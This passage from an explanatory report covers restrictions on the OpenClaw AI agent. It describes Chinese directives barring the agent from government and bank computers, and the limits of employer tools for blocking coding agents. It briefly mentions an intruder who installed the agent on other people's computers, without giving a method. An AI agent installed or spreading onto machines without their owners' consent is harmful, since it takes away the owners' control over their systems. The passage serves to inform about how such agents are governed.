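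The joint guidance is not legally binding. China took a firmer approach to OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's intruder had installed on other people's computers. In March 2026 Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that several had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that it could be checked and possibly removed. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used their employer's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the National Vulnerability Database, which later issued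 the alert about Claude Code, also published security guidelines for OpenClaw.

Employers may find such rules hard to enforce. Microsoft offers a tool that can cut a computer off from company systems if it contains a forbidden program. But in November 2026, administrators could not yet use it to forbid editor extensions, npm packages or standalone programs, which are common ways to install a coding agent.
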